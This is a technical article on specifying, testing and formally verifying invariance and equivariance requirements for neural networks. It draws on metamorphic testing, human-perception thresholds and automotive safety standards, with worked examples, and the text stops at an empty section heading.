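# Testing and verifying invariance and equivariance in neural networks

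## Invariance, equivariance and the difference between testing and proof

A function is *invariant* under a transformation when transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is *equivariant* when transforming the input changes the output in a prescribed way. Mathematicians use both terms to describe symmetry, but for neural networks they also serve as requirements, which are statements of what the network must do, precise enough that observed behaviour can violate them. A network that looks for pedestrians in camera images should find the same person whether they appear on the left or the right. A network that forecasts a vote from a list of voters' ages should give the same forecast whatever the order of the list. Engineers can check such a requirement by testing, which means running the network on chosen inputs and judging the outputs, or by formal verification, which means proving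 that the property holds for every input in a stated set.

### A trained network as a function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input list holds the pixel values and the output list holds a score for each class. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies an activation function, and the results become the inputs of the next layer. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The whole network is a function F, and F(x) is its output for the input x.

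Bollig's lecture notes contain two networks small enough to work through on paper. Both take two numbers, x1 and x2, pass them through three ReLU units and return one number. One of them has only 0, 1 and −1 as weights and computes the larger of its inputs exactly. The other has the untidy weights that training tends to leave behind:

u1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2)

u2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)

u3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)

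F(x1, x2) = 0.24·u1 + 0.84·u2 + 0.97·u3 + 0.07

Its output is 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). So it computes approximately the maximum of its two inputs, though few people would guess that from the weights.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs on a collection of examples come close to the labels that people have attached. Developers normally split their dataset into three parts, and the EU's AI Act defines each part in law. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are for fitting the learnable parameters, validation data are for evaluating the trained system and tuning the settings that training does not fit, and testing data are for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance. The result of testing is usually a single figure, the share of test examples that the network gets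 right.

### Why a test-set score does not test a requirement

Software engineers use "test" in a narrower sense. A unit test runs one component by itself on a chosen input and checks the output against a requirement. If the requirement is "return the larger of two numbers", a test supplies (4, 9) and expects 9. If the output is anything else, the engineer knows which requirement was violated. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists this "requirements-based test" among its methods for unit testing. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the software part of that standard to see which parts still apply when the component is a trained model. They concluded that requirements-based testing still applies, but only to the extent that someone has written a partial specification, a formal constraint that every input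 and output must satisfy but that doesn't fully determine the output.

A test set cannot replace a specification. Its labels record what people saw in particular images, without giving a rule that connects them. A score of 98% does not show whether the remaining 2% have something in common, such as pedestrians near the edge of the frame. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set is necessarily incomplete, that nobody can guarantee it is representative, and that safety-critical cases are often rare. The same applies to a test set, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. They also interpret the standard strictly, treating each failure on the test set as serious and in need of its own assessment. This is hard to reconcile with a field where a non-zero error rate is normal.

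Nobody knows how to write a full requirement for perception. Bollig observes that a person who could write down which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki try to specify pedestrians, but "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head" excludes someone in a wheelchair whose head is out of view, and "less than 8 feet tall" describes nearly everything on the street. However, people can often state exactly how a change to the picture should affect the answer.

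### The two definitions

Let g be a transformation of inputs, for instance "move the picture ten pixels to the right". The network F is invariant under g if, for every input x,

F(g(x)) = F(x).

It is equivariant if, for every input x,

F(g(x)) = g'(F(x)),

where g' is a transformation of outputs. Invariance is the special case in which g' does nothing, as *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) points out. The requirement has to name g' in advance. Take a network that never gives two different inputs the same output: for any g whatever, some g' will make the equation true after the fact, so a requirement that left g' open would exclude nothing.

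A pedestrian classifier should be invariant under translation, meaning that its yes-or-no output should not change when the pedestrian moves within the frame. A bounding-box detector returns the corners of a rectangle around the pedestrian, say (40, 60) and (80, 160). When the picture moves ten pixels to the right, the corners should become (50, 60) and (90, 160). Here g acts on the image by moving pixels, while g' acts on the corner coordinates by adding 10 to two of the four numbers. An invariant detector would incorrectly leave the box where it was.

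Reordering the inputs also gives cases of both invariance and equivariance. Bollig's example of permutation invariance is the forecast from voters' ages, which is a single number. His example of equivariance is a network that receives an infection probability for each member of a hospital's staff and decides for each person whether they should go into quarantine. If the staff are listed in a different order, the decisions should be reordered in the same way. *Deep Sets* (2017) shows that when the elements come from a countable collection, the invariant functions are exactly those of the form ρ(Σ φ(x)), where φ processes each element separately and ρ processes the sum of the results. The output is the same for any order of the elements because the order does not affect the sum.

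The transformation g can also be non-geometric. For example, Salay and Czarnecki list snow, lighting, season and clutter among the changes that a pedestrian classifier should tolerate.

### A signal of three numbers

The cyclic shift S moves every number in a signal one place to the right and wraps the last one round to the front. It turns the signal x = (2, 8, 4) into S(x) = (4, 2, 8).

The maximum is 8 both before and after the shift. Shifting never adds or removes a number, so the maximum of any signal stays the same, which means the maximum is invariant under S.

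The moving average A replaces each number with the mean of itself and its right-hand neighbour, treating the first number as the last one's neighbour. Averaging the original gives A(x) = (5, 6, 3), and shifting that result gives (3, 5, 6). Shifting first gives (4, 2, 8), and averaging that also gives (3, 5, 6). Both orders give the same result, with S as both g and g'.

The numerical check tested only one signal. We can prove the result for every three-number signal by replacing the numbers with letters. The average of (a, b, c) is ((a+b)/2, (b+c)/2, (c+a)/2). The average of the shifted signal (c, a, b) is ((c+a)/2, (a+b)/2, (b+c)/2), which is the previous list moved one place to the right.

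Equivariance fails if the last number has no neighbour and the average uses zero instead, as image networks often do at the edge of a picture. The original signal now gives (5, 6, 2), which shifts to (2, 5, 6), while the shifted signal gives (3, 5, 4). The distance between F(g(x)) and g'(F(x)) is the *equivariance error*. It is 2 here, measured as the largest difference between corresponding entries. Real networks seldom have zero error, so a requirement usually states a *tolerance*, the largest error it allows.

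### Groups of transformations

Shifting twice is also a cyclic shift, and shifting three times restores the signal. Doing nothing (the identity), applying S once and applying S twice form a *group* because applying any two of them in succession has the same effect as one of the three, and each has an inverse that undoes it. For example, applying S twice undoes S. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, a 2022 paper on sequence models, uses the name "cyclic shift group".

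Tests can in principle cover every transformation in a finite group, but there may be too many to try in practice. Three shifts are easy to test, but ten items can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty items in about 2.4 × 10^18. Rotations through an arbitrary angle form a continuous group, so no list can include them all.

Group structure can also reduce the work of establishing invariance. If F(S(x)) = F(x) for every x, then F(S(S(x))) = F(S(x)) = F(x), so F is invariant under the double shift. The first equality uses the property at the input S(x) rather than at x, so testing S only on the signal x does not show whether shifting x twice changes the output.

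Many transformations of practical interest have no inverse, so they belong to no group. Snow in a photograph hides what is behind it, and when a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters. The definitions of invariance and equivariance still apply, because they require only the transformation g, not an inverse.

### The test oracle problem

Every test needs a *test oracle*, the rule that decides whether an observed output passes. Often the rule compares the output with a known right answer, but one may be unavailable even for a simple program. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12. Without another trustworthy way to compute sines, the tester cannot tell whether this is correct. This is called the oracle problem, and it is acute for unlabelled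 images.

A tester who doesn't know the correct outputs can still check how they should be related. For example, since sin(x) = sin(π − x), the tester can run a sine program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the general method in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. It applies directly to invariance and equivariance. The tester takes an original example from the dataset, the *seed input*, applies g to obtain the *transformed input*, runs the network on both and checks whether the outputs stand in the required relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from language, in which replacing a word with a synonym that preserves sentiment should leave the predicted sentiment unchanged. A change reveals an error without anyone having to check either label. Terragni (2026) stresses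 in *From Untestable to Testable* that people write the relation once and can then use it to check any number of automatically generated pairs, whereas labelling takes human effort for every input.

An invariance test compares two outputs with each other, without a label. If the test fails and the requirement itself is sound, at least one output is wrong, but the test does not identify which. If it passes, both outputs may still be wrong. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement-learning policies, describes such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

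### Invariant but wrong, accurate but not invariant

A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is invariant under every transformation, so it would pass every invariance test even though it never detects a pedestrian.

Less extreme versions are common. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests, most of them invariance checks, on three language models from 2023 and 2024. Their datasets had labels, so they could check whether the relation held when the model's answer was correct and when it was wrong. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's answer to the seed input was wrong. In about 11%, the relation failed although the answer was right. Both figures are rough, since part of the comparison relied on an automatic similarity score, and only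 62% of a manually inspected sample of violations were real faults. One of the four tasks doesn't need the similarity score because the answer is one of three fixed labels. In that task, the shares were 23% and 13%. The model's answer was wrong in about 29% of that task's tests, so the relation failed to detect roughly four in five wrong answers.

Conversely, a network can be accurate without being invariant, as is well documented for images. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the visible part of a picture by one pixel, as a tiny turn of the camera would, and checked whether any such move changed the predicted class. The image model DINOv2 classified 84% of the pictures correctly, but its answer changed under some one-pixel move for about 6.5% of them. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which network would be stable. ResNet-50, with 77% accuracy, changed its answer on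 about 13.5% of the pictures, while AFC, a network whose design guarantees invariance under cyclic shifts, had 75% accuracy and changed its answer on under 3%. AFC still changed some answers because a camera movement is not a cyclic shift.

These results go against the common belief that convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture, are translation-invariant. Salay and Czarnecki recommend them for a translation requirement for that reason. The sliding step is equivariant, like the moving average. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of invariance to the layers after it. Pooling layers summarise fixed windows of pixels, and those windows line up again only when the shift is a whole multiple of their width. The final dense layers then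 give each position its own weight, so shifting the input can change the output. With weights 1, 2 and 3, for example, the signal (2, 8, 4) adds up to 30 and its shifted copy (4, 2, 8) to 32. Replacing most of the dense layers with an average over all positions cut the mean relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05, a clear improvement, but did not make the network invariant.

### Some inputs or every input

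Testing checks a network on the inputs that someone ran, while formal verification covers a whole set of inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where X is the set of admissible inputs, f the network and ψ the property its output must have. In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. Showing that none exists proves the property, and finding one gives the engineer a concrete failure to study. If the verifier runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse to decide, the question stays open.

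Bollig's approximate maximum illustrates the difference. A maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so we require that swapping x1 and x2 changes the output by at most 0.05. In one test, (3, 2) gives 3.049 and (2, 3) gives 3.052. In another, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (9, 4) gives 9.011. Both tests pass, but they cover only two pairs out of infinitely many. A proof can cover the set X of all pairs of numbers between 1 and 10. Within that range, u1 and u2 are always positive, and u3 is positive only when the first input is larger. Call the larger number a and the smaller b. The output is 0.9972a − 0.0048b + 0.07 when b comes first and 0.9943a − 0.0019b + 0.07 when a comes first. The difference is 0.0029(a − b), which is at most 0.0261, so the requirement holds for every pair in X, tested or not.

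The proof covers only inputs in X. Outside X, swapping the two inputs can change the output, which is 92.79 for (4, 93) and 96.55 for (93, 4). When the inputs are that far apart, the weighted sum inside u2 turns negative, ReLU sets it to zero, and the formula used in the proof no longer applies.

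## Writing the requirement

The requirement on Bollig's small network was that swapping any two inputs between 1 and 10 could change the output by at most 0.05. The network passed, but it would have failed with a tolerance of 0.02 or without the limits on the inputs. Most invariance requirements start out much vaguer, such as "rotation should not matter", and someone has to specify details such as the tolerance and the range of inputs before a test can be meaningful.

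### The five parts

A checkable requirement has five parts: the inputs it covers, the transformation, the range of the transformation, the expected change in the output, and the tolerance. The table lists these parts for two networks, with invented numbers.

| Part | Pedestrian classifier | Steering network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Daytime images from the front camera that show a pedestrian at least 60 pixels tall | Frames from the centre camera on country roads without signs or lane markings |
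| Transformation | Rotation about the centre of the image | Left-right mirroring |
| Range | Any angle from −3 to 3 degrees | None to choose, since a picture is either mirrored or not |
| Expected change | None | The steering angle changes sign |
| Tolerance | 0.05 in the score for "pedestrian" | 1 degree |

The classifier's requirement is that for every such image, rotating it by any angle from −3 to 3 degrees shall change the "pedestrian" score by at most 0.05. The limit on the angle keeps the requirement from covering upside-down pedestrians, and the restriction to such images excludes pictures from far outside the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system has to work. RBT4DNN, a requirements-based testing method described in the next section, puts such requirements into an if-then-shall template.

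There may be no rule that gives the expected change. Suppose a detector draws an upright box around an object and the picture turns by 45 degrees. A ball that fills a square box still fills a square box of the same size, but a stick lying along the diagonal of that box ends up vertical or horizontal, and its new box is a thin strip. The two objects had the same box before the turn and different ones after it, so no g' can compute the new box from the old. An engineer who wants a rotation requirement here has to write it for something that rotates exactly, such as the position of the pedestrian's head, or keep the angle small and choose a tolerance large enough to cover the difference.

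A tolerance can limit how far a single output may move, or how many inputs may exceed that limit. A classifier that returns only "yes" or "no" can't change its answer slightly, so its tolerance is either zero or a share of inputs whose answers may change. A tolerance on a numerical output must allow for rounding error.

### Other kinds of partial specification

Invariance is one of several kinds of partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki begin with the most general kind, which pairs a precondition with a postcondition. If an input satisfies the precondition, the input and its output together must satisfy the postcondition. For a network that computes the maximum of two numbers, the precondition might be "both numbers lie between 1 and 10" and the postcondition "the output is at least as large as both numbers". This specification is partial because it allows 3, 4 or 50 as the output for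 (3, 2). Adding "and equals one of them" to the postcondition makes it complete, because each pair then has exactly one permissible output.

For a classifier, the conditions can be necessary or sufficient. Of the two pedestrian rules in the previous section, "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head" is sufficient, because anything that meets it is very probably a pedestrian. "Less than 8 feet tall" is necessary, because anything that fails it is very probably not one. A wheelchair user whose head is out of view and a litter bin both meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the two conditions allow either answer for each. Salay and Czarnecki also list looser kinds of knowledge, such as the distribution of pedestrians' heights, an outline that every pedestrian must fit within, and the fact that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. Comparing outputs with a distribution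 can show that a large set of them looks odd, but not that any single output is wrong.

An invariance requirement adds something only if the rest of the specification is incomplete. Any network that meets the complete specification of a maximum is already invariant under swapping, because the larger of 3 and 2 is also the larger of 2 and 3. The partial specification allows a network to return 3 for (3, 2) and 50 for (2, 3), but a swap requirement rules that out. More seriously, a network that finds the wheelchair user on the left of the picture and misses her on the right violates translation invariance without violating the necessary or the sufficient condition. Perception tasks never have a complete specification, so invariances nearly always add something there. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and a separate specification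 of the dataset.

### The grounding problem

In formal logic, the sufficient condition is that the image contains an object with parts l, l', t, a, a' and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l'), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a') and Head(h) are all true and the parts connect in the right way. To check this on an array of pixels, a program needs definitions of Leg and Torso, which nobody can write for the same reason that nobody could define a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest notations closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model of the body, but admit that the best-known model of that type still learns partly from examples.

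Invariance requirements mostly avoid the need to define what an image shows. A program can shift a picture exactly ten pixels to the right and compare the network's outputs for the two versions without such a definition. But if the requirement covers only images "that show a pedestrian", human labels have to stand in for the missing definition. Transformations such as snow raise a similar problem because no formula defines them. Engineers write or train a program that adds snow to a picture, and the requirement then covers whatever that program draws. If the program scatters white dots, passing the tests shows that the network tolerates white dots, but not necessarily real snow.

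### Symmetries that do not hold

A precise requirement can still be wrong. A printed 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a perfect digit reader would fail a test for invariance under half-turns. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call a symmetry correct for an input if the right answer for the transformed input is the one the symmetry requires, incorrect if it is not, and extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs in use. In their digit example, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6 and extrinsic for 4.

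They also built a network that must give the same answer for all eight versions of a digit produced by quarter-turns and mirroring. It recognised 63% of printed 6s and 76% of printed 9s, while an ordinary network recognised 95% and 96%. This loss is predictable, because a network that cannot distinguish 6 from 9 gets at most half of these digits right, which limits its accuracy over all ten digits to 90%. The network reached 92.5%, probably because a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. With handwritten digits, accuracy on 2s also fell, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a 2 flipped top to bottom can look like a 5, which few people would think of when writing a requirement.

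A symmetry may also hold for one of a robot's tasks but not another. Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot arm either stack a triangle on a cube or sort the two objects, with the cube going to the left and the triangle to the right. Mirroring the scene should mirror the arm's movement when it stacks but not when it sorts, because the cube still belongs on the left. A mirror requirement for this robot would have to specify stacking in its first part.

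Mirrored roads raise a similar problem. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a common way to get extra training data for a steering network, which is to flip the camera frame left to right and reverse the sign of the steering angle. The corresponding requirement is the equivariance F(mirror(x)) = −F(x). The requirement applies only to the centre camera, because flipping a side camera's picture swaps the left and right viewpoints. It also assumes that the car could meet the mirrored road. Mirroring an American highway puts traffic on the left, which is illegal in America, though it roughly matches roads in Australia.

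Mirrored footage of right-hand driving only roughly resembles left-hand driving. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) trained the steering network PilotNet on mirrored American images and ran it on Australian highways. Its mean squared error was 930, higher than when the same network was trained on unmirrored American images. Further training on Australian footage reduced the error to 3.5, the lowest of the four networks they compared. They attribute the poor result to the reversed signs, lettering and vehicle positions, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing the signs. They also describe flipping the images without mentioning the steering angles. If the angles kept their sign, that alone would have taught the network to turn the wrong way.

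Mirroring can be detectable even in photographs without text. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell mirrored photographs from originals. On Instagram pictures of people, the networks were right 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to 80% with random cropping, which suppresses some traces of image compression, and to 74% when the training pictures also contained no text. The networks detected mirroring from shirt buttons, the way people hold guitars, and camera artefacts that no person can see. The effect varies a lot between datasets, and on another collection of photographs the same networks did little better than guessing (55 to 59%). Still, a network that fails a mirror test may have reacted to a detail that mirroring changes, such as a shirt collar.

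### Where the numbers come from

Some ranges follow from how the vehicle moves. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a taxiing aircraft with a network that detects No Entry signs and warns the crew. The top speed is 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the network must detect signs from as far away as 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 more while braking, so the warning must come at least 66 metres before the sign. Between 85 and 66 metres, the sign grows in the image by a factor of about 1.3. A defensible scaling requirement is therefore that enlarging an image taken at 85 metres by any factor up to 1.3 shall not stop the network from detecting the sign.

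The sensor's mounting determines other requirements. If a bracket holds the camera level to within 1 degree and the car body rolls by up to 2 degrees in a bend, pictures can tilt by up to 3 degrees. Pai assumes a calibrated and stably mounted camera. An engineer who relies on that assumption to leave out a rotation requirement should have the mounting checked.

The tolerance can also come from the surrounding system. Pai starts with the acceptable rate of a failure that has minor consequences, one in a thousand flight hours, and allows the network two missed signs in 10,000 flights. From that he derives how many of 12 successive images the network may miss. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. The car's tracking software loses the obstacle after the detector misses it 9 times in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash.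 A percentage would be the wrong form of tolerance here, because a miss rate of 1.4%, or 14 misses in 1,000 images, may be harmless if the misses are scattered and fatal if they are consecutive.

Before choosing any numbers, engineers have to decide which conditions need a requirement. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes identifying the factors that degrade the image and then systematically mapping how they vary and interact.

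For glare, noise or frost on a windscreen, engineers can use human perception to decide how much the network should withstand, since they can't work this out from braking distances or brackets. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured how far they could rotate a natural image before people noticed. The threshold was 3.6 degrees, give or take 1.5. A rotation that people can't see should not change a classifier's answer. But people recognise a car at much larger angles, so a threshold for noticing gives only the smallest range that a requirement should cover.

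### A range measured on people

A threshold for recognition is more useful, but measuring one takes a larger experiment. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay et al., 2020) proposed setting ranges this way and tried the idea on an object detector. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) turned it into a full procedure. The principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's.

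They chose the transformations using a checklist of hazards in computer vision, keeping the 954 of its 1,470 entries that they considered relevant to single images. Of 50 transformations in two standard software libraries, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They then took one per hazard, which left eight: changes to RGB values, contrast and brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

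The settings of these transformations make a poor scale for the range, because a brightness setting that helps the viewer of a dark photograph washes out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the *visual change* between the original and the transformed image, using two existing image-quality formulas. VSNR estimates whether a difference is visible, and VIF estimates how much of the visual information survives, where 1 means no loss. The visual change is 0 if the difference is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 − VIF otherwise. A poster with the same title, by Hu, Marsso and colleagues, illustrates the scale with frost. At 0.005 the picture has hardly changed, at 0.71 the change is still reasonable, and at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object.

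The procedure produces two kinds of requirement. Under *correctness-preservation*, accuracy on transformed images, up to a threshold of visual change, must be at least as high as accuracy on the originals. Checking this requires labels. Under *prediction-preservation*, the network must keep its original answer as often across the whole permitted range of changes as it does for the smallest changes. This is a statistical invariance requirement and can be checked without labels.

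A small example in the paper shows how tests of correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation can give different results. The image classifier ResNet50 labelled one of three original photographs correctly, and two of six brightened or darkened copies. Accuracy was a third both times, so correctness-preservation held. But the network kept its original answer on only five of the six copies, compared with all three of the least altered ones, so prediction-preservation failed. Neither requirement is enough alone because, according to the poster, a network can keep its accuracy while recognising different objects before and after the change, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

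To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues showed photographs to about 2,000 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a machine fair. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The team collected 80,000 answers for photographs from the ImageNet collection, half of them on transformed images. They then sorted the image pairs by amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the amount at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

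| Transformation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
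| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For frost, then, a car classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs shall not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84. Each threshold applies only to one task and one kind of image. People begin to have trouble with JPEG compression at 0.94 on ImageNet but at 0.60 on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures. Within ImageNet, Hu and colleagues found that random subsets with 60% of the images gave much the same curves as the full data. This is a weak test because the subsets were drawn from the full data.

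### Checking a network against the thresholds

The check uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty of a result by drawing repeatedly from the same data. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, allowing repeats, and added random amounts of noise within the permitted range. They subtracted the accuracy on the noisy images from the accuracy on the originals. The mean difference was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. ResNet50 fails because the sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

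ResNet50's failure is only weak evidence that noise reduces its accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%, but subtracting the margin from the estimated loss, instead of adding it, gives −0.0055, so the data are compatible with no loss. The rule fails a network unless the data show that it meets the requirement, which is reasonable for safety, but it also sets the tolerance at zero. A network unaffected by noise would pass only about one time in twenty, because random variation would have to make it look clearly better on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 would pass with a stated tolerance of two percentage points, since the upper bound on its loss, 0.0145, is less than 0.02, but it would fail with a tolerance of one percentage point.

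None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The ImageNet models missed correctness-preservation by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, which the zero tolerance could explain. The CIFAR-10 models missed it by 0.8 to 8 points, and the larger gaps are a real weakness. The tests also revealed inconsistency that accuracy did not show. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven on both the usual benchmark and correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation.

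All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 14 transformations, 7,718 participants, 16 object categories and 21 models, including DINOv2 and other vision transformers. It replaced the threshold with average performance over the whole scale of visual change, from 0 to 1. No model matched human accuracy over the full range, but three matched or beat people at keeping the same answer after Gaussian noise was added. These models are also old now, so the results support the method more than any claim about current networks.

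Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method from classification to object detection. A detector has to locate an object and name it, so they write a separate requirement for each step. They prove that a detector that meets both also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, though the reverse need not hold. Two detectors with the same overall score for finding people, 0.39, had different weaknesses. One satisfied the locating requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the naming requirement to 0.84, while the other satisfied them to 0.81 and 0.73. Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, use such requirements in the safety argument for a whole system.

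### Is human tolerance the right standard?

One can object that what people tolerate has no bearing on what a machine should tolerate. Experiments by Shen and colleagues give this objection some support. People coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but under heavy noise the networks did better when it was uniform. A tester who treats the two kinds of noise as interchangeable because people handle both equally well could miss a failure. The best three networks were also more accurate than people once Gaussian noise pushed the visual change above 0.85, so a human threshold can be too lenient for a good network.

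The main argument for the human standard is that it shows what is achievable. If people can recognise the car in a frosted picture after seeing it for a fifth of a second, the picture contains enough information, and a network should be able to recognise it too. Human performance is therefore a sensible minimum, which is how Hu and colleagues use it, but matching it is not enough for safety. If fog hides a pedestrian from both people and the network, the network can miss the pedestrian and still meet a human-based requirement, but the car still has to stop. A driver would slow down in fog, which an experiment with 200-millisecond glimpses cannot capture. If the hazard analysis calls for a wider range than people can manage, the developers need another sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

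The visual-change formula works for changes to pixel values, such as noise and blur, but Shen and colleagues say that geometric changes would need a different measure. Such a measure may be hard to find. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared six image-quality formulas, not including VIF, with human observers, and none reproduced human thresholds for rotation, shifting, scaling and changes of lighting. For a rotation requirement, engineers therefore have to measure human recognition directly in degrees of rotation or derive the range of angles from the camera's mounting.

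## Choosing test cases from the dataset

The rotation requirement for the pedestrian classifier covers every daytime image from the front camera that shows a pedestrian at least 60 pixels tall, and every angle from −3 to 3 degrees. A tester can't run all of these combinations and has to choose some. Each test case consists of a seed input, an angle and the rule for passing. A thousand images at seven angles make 7,000 test cases, but if every image shows someone crossing the middle of the frame in sunshine, passing them all reveals little about pedestrians at the edge of the frame in fog.

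### Four ways to derive a test case

ISO 26262 lists four methods for deriving unit tests: analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. The standard was written for ordinary code, so most of the methods need some adjustment for a neural network.

The tester analyses a requirement part by part and writes tests for what each part demands. One such test uses a daytime photograph of a pedestrian 150 pixels tall, rotated by 2 degrees, and the tester records which requirement it came from. This analysis also exposes gaps in the wording. For example, it may be unclear whether dusk counts as daytime, or whether the 60-pixel limit applies to the whole person or only the visible part when a parked van hides their legs. The tester can't tell which images belong in the test until someone resolves these questions.

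An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the tester expects the software to treat alike, so that testing a few is enough to cover the rest. For rotation, the tester can group pedestrians by their position in the frame. When an image turns by 3 degrees about its centre, a pedestrian 50 pixels from the centre moves by less than 3 pixels, while one 600 pixels away moves by 31. The tester might also separate clockwise from anticlockwise turns, and near pedestrians from distant ones. The tester should take several seeds from each class, because the network won't necessarily process two photographs alike just because they fit the same description. In ordinary code, one test per class may be enough, since the members of a class often take the same path through the program.

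Boundary values are the edges of a permitted range. Faults in ordinary code cluster there because programmers often write "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". For the rotation requirement, the boundary tests use angles of exactly −3 and 3 degrees and pedestrians exactly 60 pixels tall. A trained network contains no hand-written comparison with 3 degrees, but the edges are still worth testing because a larger turn usually changes the picture more. In Bollig's approximate maximum, the worst case for swapping was 10 and 1, at the corner of the range. An image classifier's score may vary less regularly. It could dip at 1.7 degrees and recover by 3, so the tester needs angles in between as well.

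In error guessing, testers choose cases using what they know about earlier failures. Someone who has seen pedestrian detectors fail might pick a person leaning into the wind, a person beside a crooked lamp post, or a distant figure whose thin legs blur when software rotates the picture. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, turn such guesses into a procedure in which they name a class of defect, such as sensitivity to noise, add test data aimed at it, and measure the network again. Performance dropped in both of their case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. A drop reveals a weakness only if the new pictures lie within the operational design domain, because adding pictures that nobody could read would also lower the network's score.

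### What a random sample misses

Many teams skip these methods and draw test images at random. A random sample contains each condition in about the same proportion as the dataset, so dangerous conditions, which are often rare, get few tests. Suppose 10,000 images match the requirement, 50 of them show heavy rain, and the network violates the requirement on 15 of those 50. A random sample of 200 images contains one rain image on average and, more than a third of the time, none at all. It has about a 74% chance of missing all 15 failures. If the tester instead takes any 40 of the 50 rain images, they will include at least 5 of the failures.

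A suite chosen this way has a much higher proportion of rainy scenes than real driving does, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the network will fail in use. The suite can still be used to find violations.

### Seeds that the network has not seen

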